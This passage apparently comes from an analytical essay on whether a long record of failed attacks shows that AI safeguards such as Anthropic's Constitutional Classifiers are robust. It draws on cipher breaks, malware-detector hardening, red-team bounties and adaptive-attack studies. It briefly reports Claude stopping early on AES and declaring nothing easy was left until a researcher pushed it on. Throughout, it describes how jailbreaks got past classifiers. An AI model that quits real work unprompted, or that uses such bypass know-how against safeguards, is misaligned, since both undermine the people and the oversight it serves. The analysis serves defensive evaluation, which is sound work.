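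The same model made much less progress against AES. It sped up an attack on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800 but did not break the full cipher. This is expected if the amount of past effort matters more than the number of years. In early runs Claude kept stopping, saying that nothing easy was left to find in such a well-studied cipher, and a researcher had to tell it to look for new ideas. AES's strong reputation may discourage human researchers in much the same way, which would reduce the attack effort that is supposed to justify that reputation.

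RSA dates from 1977 and has a longer record than AES. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with academic researchers, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a Russian news report, one finding improved on the best known attack by a factor of 1,600 and made some protected signatures as easy to forge as unprotected ones. The other cut the average work needed to break each additional key in a large batch by a factor of 30. Neither threatens keys of 2048 bits or more, which had already replaced the shorter ones.

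In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and posed no immediate threat to the public. The NSA had called the discoveries a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. Because the companies withheld their methods, outsiders can't yet judge how much security has been lost, but they can conclude that the weaknesses were present while the affected systems built up their records.

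OpenAI and Anthropic urged everyone to move faster to NIST's new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics but have a shorter record. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that one of its algorithms lowered its "long-term confidence" in two of those standards, as The Straits Times reported in *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes the company's explanation that the algorithm beats older methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Choosing whether to switch standards is like choosing between the old filter and the new one, but on a much larger scale. The case for switching is that avoiding the known weaknesses justifies accepting a shorter record.

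Much the same is happening in ordinary software. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every program its researchers tried, including several major encryption libraries. The company added that language models now discover so many flaws that the people who sort, check and repair them struggle to keep up. Many of these flaws had presumably been there for years before they became so easy to find, though some may be in new code.

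More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), they expected AI to make sophisticated attack skills cheaper and more widely accessible. Several signatories sell AI or security products, so they stand to gain from the warning, but the year's discoveries also support it.

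For an AI safeguard, this changes how much future attack effort to expect. Suppose a thousand AI agents attack the old filter from the first section for one day, and an hour of an agent's work is equivalent to a tenth of an hour of a skilled tester's. The attack then adds up to 2,400 tester hours, almost as many as the 2,700 clean hours since the last repair. The optimistic forecast T/(T + x) gives the filter a 53% chance of surviving that day.

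Even that figure holds only if the agents try the same kinds of attacks as the human testers. HAWK suggests that they may find attacks that people overlooked, in which case the hours of past human testing should count for less. Flaws may also be rediscovered more often than the 5.7% a year in the RAND data. That rate came from people who worked in different ways, whereas attackers and defenders who use similar models may often find the same flaws. That would shorten the time a bypass stays secret and give developers a good reason to attack their own safeguards with the best models available.

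### From software and ciphers to AI safeguards

A developer who puts an old safeguard on a new model may carry over bypasses that attackers already know, just as software makers who reused code released new versions with flaws that were already public. Trying every known bypass before release would catch these with little effort, but it would miss new bypasses that attackers can find by building on what they know about the old ones.

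The comparison with software is weaker for patches. A software patch usually changes only a few lines. At least 61% of OpenBSD's code was unchanged after seven and a half years, so attackers had tested that code throughout the period. Retraining a classifier to fix one bypass can change its decisions on unrelated requests. Each round of retraining therefore makes earlier hours without a bypass somewhat less relevant, and it may reopen a bypass that a previous round had closed.

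AI developers have one advantage over software vendors, because they usually run their safeguards on their own servers, where a repair protects every user at once. Shi and colleagues point out that software users may leave a patch uninstalled for a long time.

Ciphers also have a formal specification, which fixes what the cipher does and what counts as breaking it, so anyone can check a claim to recover AES keys. With an AI safeguard, people may not agree that a bypass has happened, as the dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed. AI safeguards also lack a standard measure of partial progress, like the number of rounds of a cipher that an attack can break. Developers could get a rough substitute by switching off one layer of protection and timing how long testers take to get through the rest. Without such a measure, it is hard to tell a safeguard that is about to fail, as SIKE did, from one with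 a margin like AES's, because both can have a clean record.

Attackers get quicker feedback from an AI system than from most ciphers. Two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES result was correct. Someone attacking a chatbot can see immediately whether it refused, although a novice may not know whether the answer is accurate. Automated search works best when each attempt is easy to check, so AI attackers may make faster progress against AI safeguards than they have against AES.

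Nobody can test a cipher or a classifier on more than a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. AES with a 128-bit key has 2^256 combinations of key and data block, or about 10^77. A message of 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read, has about 10^5000 possible forms if the vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens. But AES applies the same short procedure to every input, so a mathematical argument about the procedure also covers untested inputs. A classifier learns its behaviour from examples, and developers have no comparable argument for it. Blocking a million harmful requests in familiar wording is good evidence that it will block similar requests, but much weaker evidence that it will block one phrased in a way that neither the training data nor the testers included.

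## Experiments in which attackers learn the defence

Experimenters can control how many hours attackers spend and what they know at the start, which records from real use rarely show. They can also hold a defence fixed while the attackers improve, or the reverse. This helps answer whether an attacker's chance of success rises or falls as effort accumulates, a question that Littlewood and colleagues left open in 1993.

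### Three phases of an intrusion

In the 1990s, two Swedish researchers invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and recorded what the students did throughout. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) drew on this and similar experiments in *Security intrusion process* to propose that attackers go through three phases. In the learning phase, they seldom succeed, and when they do, it is mostly by luck. In the standard attack phase, they succeed considerably more often. In the innovative attack phase, the success rate drops again, presumably because they have used up the well-known methods and must invent their own.

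Their companion paper, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), reported that the times between breaches in the standard phase followed an exponential distribution, as expected if every hour of attack has the same chance of success. This gives some experimental support to the constant rate assumed in the forecast T/(T + x), but only for this middle phase of an attack. The rate rises before it and falls afterwards.

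*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes an earlier pilot study, which recruited final-year engineering students with a strong interest in computers. They had ordinary accounts on a working network of 22 workstations. The researchers planted no weaknesses, and the usual administrator kept his monitoring at its normal, fairly modest level. The students also had to report what they did and how they interpreted it, because an attempt that breaches nothing can still teach the attacker something useful for the next one, which an owner who logs only breaches would miss.

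The learning phase is another reason not to add casual attackers' hours to experts' hours. Suppose a newcomer needs eight hours to learn enough about a filter to attack it competently. A thousand people who each try for an hour add 1,000 hours to the record, but none of them finishes the learning phase. Ten people who each spend 100 hours also add 1,000 hours, 920 of them after the learning phase. If neither group finds a bypass, the second group's failure is far better evidence that the filter is robust.

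A quiet period late in a record may only mean that those attackers had reached the innovative phase. That explanation would also fit the old filter's record.

The three phases are still a hypothesis, based on an experiment in which students breached an ordinary network often enough for researchers to measure the time between breaches. Attackers might find only one universal jailbreak in thousands of hours against a strong AI safeguard, which is too few to reveal any phases.

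### Detectors that lose their margin

Malware detectors classify programs as malicious or harmless, and researchers can test them on programs with known dates. If a test mixes programs from all years, a detector can train on programs newer than the ones it judges, which inflates its score. Under TESSERACT, a 2019 evaluation method, researchers train detectors on older programs, test them on newer ones in realistic proportions, and track the score over time.

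*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied these rules to 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. It scored seven detectors by F1, which combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The detectors averaged 80.4 out of 100 in the first month after training, but only 26.7 over three years. Their scores fell before the experimenters had attacked them, because the apps had changed, partly through malware authors adapting to avoid detection.

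The researchers then built a program that learns to alter malware so that detectors classify it as harmless. Using only each detector's verdicts, it got 78.8% of the malware through within 20 tries. It succeeded more often when the malware was newer than the detector, with about 70% of malware from the detector's training year getting through, 79% from the following year, 89% from two years later and 95% from three years later.

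The test used only samples that all the detectors caught in their original form. The detectors could therefore still recognise the newer malware, but it took less to get it past them. If nobody tries altered versions, a safeguard can keep blocking the same requests while becoming easier to evade, and a deployment log would not show the change.

McFadden and colleagues also measured how well practice on one detector carries over to another. In the hardest case, the second detector had a different design, looked at different features of an app and came from a different training period. Altered samples that had evaded the first detector evaded the second about 41% of the time. When the program instead used what it had learned to make new samples, it succeeded 73% of the time. This comparison favours the program, which got 20 tries while each finished sample got one. Across all settings, though,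 the program overtook the reused samples within three tries on average.

Developers who switch filters because attackers have become familiar with the old one may therefore gain less protection than they hope. Even if none of the known bypasses work on the new filter, the people who found them may still have a head start.

### What hardening covers

A developer can harden a detector by attacking it, adding the successful samples to its training data and repeating the process. McFadden and colleagues did this for 15 rounds, using half of the alterations in their collection. Attackers limited to the same half then succeeded 8.7% of the time. The researchers then gave the attackers the remaining alterations in steps, without changing the detectors, and the success rate rose to 91.3%.

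Attackers' success rate against a second set of detectors, hardened against a less varied attack, rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. The better hardening therefore lowered the success rate by about 41 percentage points when attackers had only the tools the defender knew about, but by about five once their tools had doubled. These attackers could see the detectors' internal scores, which outsiders normally can't, so the success rates are probably higher than they would be against an ordinary product, though this is less reason to discount the size of the change.

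The variety of attacks mattered, as did the number of rounds. In a test where attackers and defenders both had the full collection, detectors hardened against the learning program let through 9.9% of its samples and 16.3% of those from a rival attack not used in the hardening. Detectors hardened for 15 rounds against the rival let through 35.6% of the rival's samples and 62.4% of the learning program's. A history with many hours from one kind of attacker may be weaker evidence of robustness than one would expect from its length.

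The same researchers tested what routine maintenance does to a hardened detector. They fixed the attackers' skill at its starting level and gave some detectors 400 new apps to learn from every month. The figures are averages over three years:

| Treatment of the detector | F1 score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Updated monthly | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Hardened once | 29.5 | 0.1% |
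| Hardened once, then updated monthly | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Hardened, then updated monthly with fresh attack samples | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Monthly updates kept the hardened detector useful but undid part of the hardening, and attack success rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. The updates contained no attack samples, so they gradually trained the detector on a task that no longer included resisting attacks. Adding fresh attack samples to each update nearly eliminated the problem.

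The very low figures depend on attackers who never learned the defence. When attackers could train against the hardened detectors, they got 9.9% through, compared with 0.1% when they could not. The comparison between the last two rows is still useful for reading a deployment history, because an update that improves a safeguard's everyday accuracy can look like good maintenance in the log while weakening the safeguard against attack.

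### Later attackers against earlier safeguards

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, ran a similar contest with language models, alternately developing an attacking program and a classifier. The program's collection of methods grew from 50 to 200 as it added some from public sources and variations of its own, and the researchers trained the classifier on the attacks from each stage.

The researchers saved the attacker and the classifier at seven stages. They then ran every saved attacker against every saved classifier, with up to 60 tries for each harmful request, and arranged the 49 success rates in a square table. The diagonal pairs attackers and classifiers from the same stage. On one side of it, later attackers face earlier classifiers, and on the other, earlier attackers face later ones.

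The attacker with 150 methods got past the classifier from the 50-method stage on 84% of requests, while earlier attackers had low success rates against later classifiers. Much of this difference arises because a classifier trains on earlier attacks but cannot train on later ones.

A developer who re-runs every known bypass before a release tests a later classifier against earlier attackers, which is the favourable side of the table. Old repairs held in this experiment, unlike in the malware experiment, probably because every round of training included attacks. But the 84% is a better guide to what next year's attackers may do to an unchanged classifier.

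Qi and colleagues also found some evidence for treating a long history as a sign of robustness. They held out 30 attack methods of kinds that neither side had met during development and tried them on 100 harmful requests. The attacks got past the first classifier 54% of the time and the last one 26% of the time, so the classifier had learned something more general than a list of known attacks. However, the researchers did not adapt these attacks to the classifier, so an adaptive attacker would probably succeed more than 26% of the time.

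Training against one evolving attacker may not prepare a safeguard for another. Qi and colleagues tested their attacker on the defenders released by two earlier projects, which had also developed attackers and defenders together, and it succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests. Its success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a commercial model that did not change, also rose from 73.5% with 50 methods to 92.5% with 200.

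Published defences are often tested only against attacks that were not designed to beat them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success near zero, and adaptive attackers got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The same had happened with image classifiers, where work cited by Nasr and colleagues, including Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020), showed that published defences kept falling to variations on known attacks. The original near-zero figures may well have been correct for the attacks used. But those attacks were mostly old or general-purpose ones, not tailored to the defence, so even a very large number of them would have been little evidence of robustness against attackers who adapt.

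### Why the records of several layers do not multiply

Developers usually stack several safeguards, and each layer may have its own history. If two layers each let through 10% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that together they let through 1%. That is correct only if the layers fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that judge the same input:

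chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' separate failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each layer fails 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, both fail together 5.5% of the time, whereas multiplying the two rates would give 1%.

To measure how far real layers depart from independence, Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and attacked each one separately with 100 harmful requests in three independent runs. With no safeguard, 74% of attacks succeeded. The strongest safeguard, a separate classifier, cut this to 3%. The other six each allowed between 65% and 75%. If those six failed independently, about 14% of attacks would get past all of them, which is the product of their individual rates. When the researchers attacked the six together, 57% succeeded.

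Multiplying the success rates gives a badly wrong result here because some requests fail even against the bare model. Six safeguards that did nothing would each show an attack success rate of 74%, but multiplying the six rates would give 16%, since the calculation counts the same failures once for each layer.

A more careful estimate, counting only the requests that got past all six layers when the researchers attacked each layer separately, was 47%, still well below the measured 57%. On a second model that refuses more readily, the same method predicted 1.3%, but the stack let through 6.3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to how the layers interact once assembled.

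Luck may also explain some of it. If an attack on a given request works 80% of the time regardless of the safeguard, it will succeed in all six separate runs only 26% of the time, but it will get through a useless stack 80% of the time. Either way, a developer can't work out how strong a stack is from its parts and has to have someone attack the whole stack.

The experiment gives little reason to think that particular pairs of layers share a specific weakness. Excluding the strong classifier, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguards had a similar correlation, 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Controlling for that difficulty removed 71% of the average association. A layer's past success rate therefore depends partly on which requests its attackers happened to make.

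The strong classifier's record depended on the attack method. A second method made a median of 24 attempts per request, compared with 720 for the first. As expected with fewer attempts, it did much worse than the first method against the other six safeguards. But it succeeded 19% of the time against the classifier, compared with 3% for the first method. Ranking the two methods by number of attempts would therefore have given the wrong order for the classifier.

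Using all seven layers also increased refusals on a set of harmless requests to 83%, from 26% with the classifier alone. The full stack let through 2% of attacks, no clear improvement on the classifier's 3%.

Both target models were small, and most of the safeguards were weak against these attacks. Stronger safeguards might complement each other better. They would also be harder to study this way, since the correlation between two safeguards' failures is impossible to estimate well if one of them almost never fails.

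### Motives, budgets and access

Experiments of this kind can't predict how many people will attack a safeguard or how long they will persist, and a developer needs both figures to estimate future attack effort. In Olovsson and colleagues' account, attackers weigh what a breach is worth to them, in money, revenge, curiosity or satisfaction, against the effort it takes and the consequences of getting caught. Students with permission to attack a network face much smaller consequences than criminals do, and the researchers also had to rule out breaches that could have harmed the network's other users. An attacking program has no motive and continues until it succeeds or its allowance runs out, whereas a person may give up after an hour or move to a less protected product.

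The attackers' resources in these experiments are also artificial, too large in some cases and too small in others. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could hold at all, so their 90% figure does not measure how much effort and skill it takes to break one. A defence that takes an attacker a week to break may be worth having even if it always fails eventually. Qi and colleagues ran their attacker on a small open language model with 7 billion parameters. A group with access to a leading model might learn much faster.

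The laboratory attackers could also keep submitting requests without losing their accounts, but 60 tries would be difficult against a developer that bans users after a few suspicious requests. Red-team exercises on working products, such as those on Anthropic's classifiers, and comparisons of successive commercial models come closer to real conditions, but the organisers still decide who takes part and what they may do.

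Real attackers can also share what they learn, which makes the forecast T/(T + x) too optimistic. Olovsson and colleagues left the effects of collaboration to later experiments.

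## Anthropic's classifiers from prototype to product

Anthropic has published test results for its Constitutional Classifiers since January 2025, so outsiders can follow one AI safeguard from prototype to product. The name refers to a method of making classifiers, which Anthropic has used to build successive versions. With each new version, the company had to decide how much weight to give the tests of earlier ones.

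### Filters trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The developer writes a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. One example allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers in every category. Software translates and rephrases them and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, while another model generates further attacks. The developer adds a pool of harmless requests to the training data so that the classifiers also learn what not to block.

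Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material. One checked each request, and the other scored the answer as the model produced it and stopped the answer once the score passed a threshold. A lower threshold stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones, so a developer can make a classifier more robust by making the product less useful. A test result therefore means little without the refusal rate at the same threshold.

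### Two red-team programmes

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, chosen from 800 applicants, to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. They tried to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions.

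Anthropic usually gives the effort as more than 3,000 hours, which is the low end of the researchers' 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours. They calibrated the estimate with participants' self-reported hours, which may be too high.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. That rate was too high for a commercial product, so the programme tested whether classifiers could stop universal jailbreaks at all.

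One report did look like a universal jailbreak at first, but the researchers traced it to a software flaw that let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. They did not count the report as a universal jailbreak. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of classifiers but too generous in a deployment history, because an attacker doesn't care which part of the system failed.

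Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, also criticized the target, arguing on his blog that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. Nine reports did meet the half-detail standard on more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues thought many of these answers had scored well because they were long or because the attackers had reworded the questions to make them more innocent. When they required as much detail as an unprotected model gave, no report met the standard on more than five questions.

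In February 2025 Anthropic opened a second test to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the research, participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question. The four who finished took an estimated 33 hours at minimum and 50 on average.

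Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline. The challenge therefore produced one, two or four universal jailbreaks, depending on the definition.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Even if both systems had been equally robust, the forecast T/(T + x) gives a safeguard that has gone 3,000 hours without failing only a 45% chance of surviving 3,700 more. Participants in the public challenge also got much better feedback. An automated grader marked their answers at once, whereas for most of the first programme people learned which answers had passed and could then resubmit their report only once. The grader seems to have mattered a great deal, since the people who solved the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. A criminal would have no such grader and would have to test the instructions in a laboratory.

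The questions also differed, and some are much easier to get answered than others. In the invited programme, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest.

The public challenge is the more informative of the two tests of robustness because some participants got past the classifiers, which gave an estimate of the effort required. That estimate applies to unusually skilled or persistent people. Participants averaged about 11 hours each, so most stopped long before reaching the fastest finisher's time. Some might have succeeded with more time, but the contest ended after a week.

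The five days without a full success are weaker evidence, because someone who needs 33 hours of work will take several days, and Anthropic did not announce cash prizes until the third day. Four people then finished close together, which fits the learning phase that Jonsson and Olovsson proposed, in which attackers rarely succeed until they know the system.

### The limits Anthropic put on its own evidence

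In May 2025, Anthropic deployed classifiers with its new model, Claude Opus 4, as part of a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. It applied these protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Its safeguards report used both red-team programmes as evidence, although neither had tested the classifiers Anthropic was about to deploy.

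Anthropic gave three reasons why the results might not carry over. The new classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic wanted them to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be less robust. Real attackers might need answers to easier questions than the ones in the tests. Few AI products had used such classifiers until then, so jailbreakers had little reason to learn how to defeat them. Anthropic expected jailbreakers to adapt and its own defences to improve, but did not predict which side would gain more.

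A developer can reduce the first two problems by testing the new version on the right questions. The third gets worse the longer the classifiers protect a popular product.

To connect the old evidence to the new system, Anthropic re-ran attacks from its earlier bug bounty, which paid outsiders to report bypasses, using only those that had produced harmful detail. The classifiers that had withstood the invited programme blocked 93.1% of these attacks, and the new, smaller classifiers blocked 98.3%. This is good evidence that the new classifiers were no weaker against known attacks. But the attackers had been working against an early version, so the comparison resembles the favourable side of Qi and colleagues' table, where earlier attackers face later classifiers.

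Anthropic also argued that a jailbreak often makes the model less useful. On seven of the eight questions in the public challenge, successful answers averaged between 59% and 75% of an unprotected model's score. Part of this gap comes from the rules, because participants moved on to the next question as soon as they passed.

Anthropic tested this more directly in a small trial that asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. Eight had only the internet, eight also had an unprotected model, and eight had the protected model with a working jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. With eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming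 that other jailbreaks reduce the model's abilities as much. Still, a list of bypasses is more useful if it records how good the model's answers were under each one.

### How Anthropic repairs a bypass

Anthropic planned to learn of new jailbreaks from several sources. The bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Contractors searched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys. Slower, more powerful classifiers were to search past conversations for bypasses that the live classifiers had missed. Anthropic (2026) also reported that it had strengthened its safeguards after each case of malicious use it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

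When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, its response depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how good the answers it produces are, what resources a repair would require and how many legitimate users the repair would block. Adjusting the classifiers often takes one to ten days. If the jailbreak exposes a basic weakness in the design, Anthropic may need weeks or months to build a new defence.

The faster repairs use a technique that Peng, Michael and colleagues describe in *Rapid Response* (2024). They gave a language model one successful example of each of six kinds of attack, had it write about 1,000 variations on each kind, and trained a classifier on these variations. This cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15. A filter that searched for telltale text patterns also worked well against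 the original attacks, but its effectiveness fell much more when the attacks changed.

Peng and colleagues prepared the altered versions in advance, so nobody was studying the repaired classifier to find a way around it. They also assumed the developer would detect the first successful attack soon after it happened.

Anthropic tried the technique on about 16,000 prompts from its invited red-team programme. It divided them by date, trained on variations of the earlier half and tested on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though putting it into a product could take days. The share of questions wrongly blocked in a set of advanced biology problems rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. As in Peng and colleagues' test, the later attackers had faced the unrepaired classifier, so the result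 is probably better than Anthropic could expect against people who notice the repair and respond to it.

On this basis Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would exist on at most one day in every five to ten. That prediction would hold if new jailbreaks appeared as often as every 50 to 100 days and each stayed usable for ten days, or if they appeared as often as every five to ten days and each was fixed in one day. To let others check such a forecast, a developer has to publish both how often jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts.

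The prediction also leaves out jailbreaks that people keep secret. Anthropic had planned to estimate the detection rate of its monitoring by running the monitoring on bounty participants and counting how many of their successful bypasses it caught. But in a February 2026 risk report, the company wrote that it had put less emphasis on this kind of monitoring because the results had not been actionable enough. After that change, a month with no known jailbreaks is weaker evidence of robustness than it would have been under the original plan.

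The bounty had meanwhile grown, with Anthropic paying up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and an average of more than 100 people a month taking part since May 2025. Participants learned more about how to get past the classifiers, but they had signed confidentiality agreements, so the bounty could add to the record of attack effort without teaching the public their methods.

Anthropic promised to review the whole argument at least once a year, and to investigate within 30 days of learning about a change that could seriously weaken the argument. Such changes include cheap jailbreaks circulating publicly, differences in protection between products, and signs that criminals pay more than the bounty for a jailbreak. Anthropic also said it would check for the same changes before releasing a model with significantly different abilities or putting an existing model on a new kind of product.

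### The redesign of 2026

Further testing exposed a weakness that retraining could not easily fix. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported two classes of attack that got past the original design because one classifier checked the request and the other checked only the answer. They replaced the pair with a single classifier that evaluates the answer together with the request.

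This cost about 50% more to run, so the researchers built a two-stage version in which a small classifier screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the production version, a linear probe, which reads the model's internal computations, does the first screening at almost no extra cost. Red-teamers attacked all four systems. The researchers counted a bypass as high-risk if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give.

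| System | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Production version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The rates fall steadily, but the counts are small. If the production version had been no better than the original design, its red-teamers would have found about four high-risk bypasses on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence for the redesign as a whole is stronger. The three newer systems together had eight high-risk bypasses in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the original rate.

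The rules also changed between tests. For the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking guides and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the low rates more impressive. But the researchers also cut the reward for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting bypasses that worked on six or seven questions. The table is meant to count those bypasses.

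The results for the original design are the best available check on Anthropic's warning that red-teamers would adapt. Participants found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions, after a self-reported average of 27 hours, compared with 50 hours in the earlier public challenge. Greater familiarity with the classifiers may explain the difference, as may a change of threshold, because this version refused only 0.073% of production traffic. This version also protected a different model, and the hours were estimated differently in the two cases. These causes can't be separated because Anthropic never had new attackers test the old system.

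The earlier evidence carried over to some parts of the redesign but not others. For the single classifier, Cunningham and colleagues used the existing request classifier without special training for its new task, so some of the evidence about it still applied. The two-stage version added a small classifier that could clear a conversation by itself and that no earlier test had covered. In production, the first stage is a probe that sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so it alone decides on the rest. Anthropic needs a new probe for each new model.

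Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours of attack, less than half the effort in the public challenge. Results for the two-stage version depended heavily on who was attacking. Nobody in its bounty found a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would. But Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty record alone would have made the system look safer than it was.

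In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a fully automated method of producing universal jailbreaks. The method needed no inside access to the system, and AISI believed it was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Almost all the hours of earlier testing came from people working largely by hand, so the classifiers had been tested very little against automated attacks.

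### Traffic that never reached the classifiers

The classifiers were first used in a product in May 2025, but for eleven months they did not run on one large part of Anthropic's traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the biological-weapons classifiers and their logs on platforms where contractors rate the company's models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges before Anthropic discovered the problem in April 2026.

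Anthropic then had a model search the conversations and flag those that were high risk, which came to 1,197. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said that the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind existed.

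Nobody had to defeat a classifier to use those platforms, so the episode doesn't make the classifiers look any weaker. But it means that 133 million exchanges add nothing to their record, and that "in use since May 2025" was only partly true. The software flaw in the invited programme was an earlier, smaller case of the same problem. A record that covers only bypasses of the classifier will miss failures like these, which can be much larger.

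### Wider filters, narrower filters and faster attackers

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had kept changing the classifiers to improve robustness and cut costs, and that it generally ran a dedicated bounty before deploying a significant change. This is a sensible response to the problem of old evidence, because it means people try to attack each major version.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with new cybersecurity classifiers and a very broad biology filter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a reporter asking the model what protein is and being passed to a less capable one. Anthropic said the broad filter let it release the model while it kept refining the classifiers, and it later narrowed the filter. Hours of attacks on the broad filter are weak evidence about the narrow one, just as tests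 of a prototype that refused 44% of traffic could not show that the product was robust. Attacks that fail against a filter that blocks almost any mention of biology may succeed once it allows most biology questions.

By autumn 2026 the attackers had changed even more than the classifiers. In October Anthropic announced that it had built a red-teaming method that outperformed the hundreds of people in its bounty, a goal it had set itself for January 2027. It compared an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September on three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers, using eight questions for each generation. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

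Anthropic has not yet published the details of the automated attack system, so outsiders can't tell how much it relied on access that an ordinary attacker would lack. If others can build something similar, a two-month bounty without a serious bypass will be weak evidence of how long the same classifier would last against such a system. Anthropic can also use the system to replace outdated evidence. Three generations of classifiers went through its bounties in less than five months, too quickly for any of them to build a long record against human attackers, but a two-day automated attack could test every new version before release.

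## Outside tests repeated across model generations

Anthropic recruited most of the people who tested its classifiers, and it kept changing the classifiers between tests. Outside testers who attack successive models from several companies can give a broader view of whether safeguards are getting harder to defeat. The UK's AISI has evaluated more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023, and it found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested.

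### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert red-teamer took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak that got the earlier system to answer requests about biological misuse. Finding one for the later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well. AISI expected a novice to need far longer to develop the second one, and warned that a model's compliance doesn't show whether a novice could use the answers.

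The two times measure different kinds of work. The red-teamer found and exploited an already public weakness in the first system, whereas AISI had to develop a new attack on the second. If somebody published that attack, the next person might also need only minutes. The longer time is still an improvement, because people who relied on public methods could defeat the first system but apparently not the second.

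Each of the two times also comes from a single test. If every hour of attack has the same chance of success, two equally robust systems would show a gap this large in favour of the second with a probability of about 2%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but AISI picked this pair as an example from a larger set, which makes luck somewhat more likely. The size of the improvement is very uncertain. Under the same assumption, the 95% interval runs from almost no improvement to a factor of about 1,600.

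### One model, very different times

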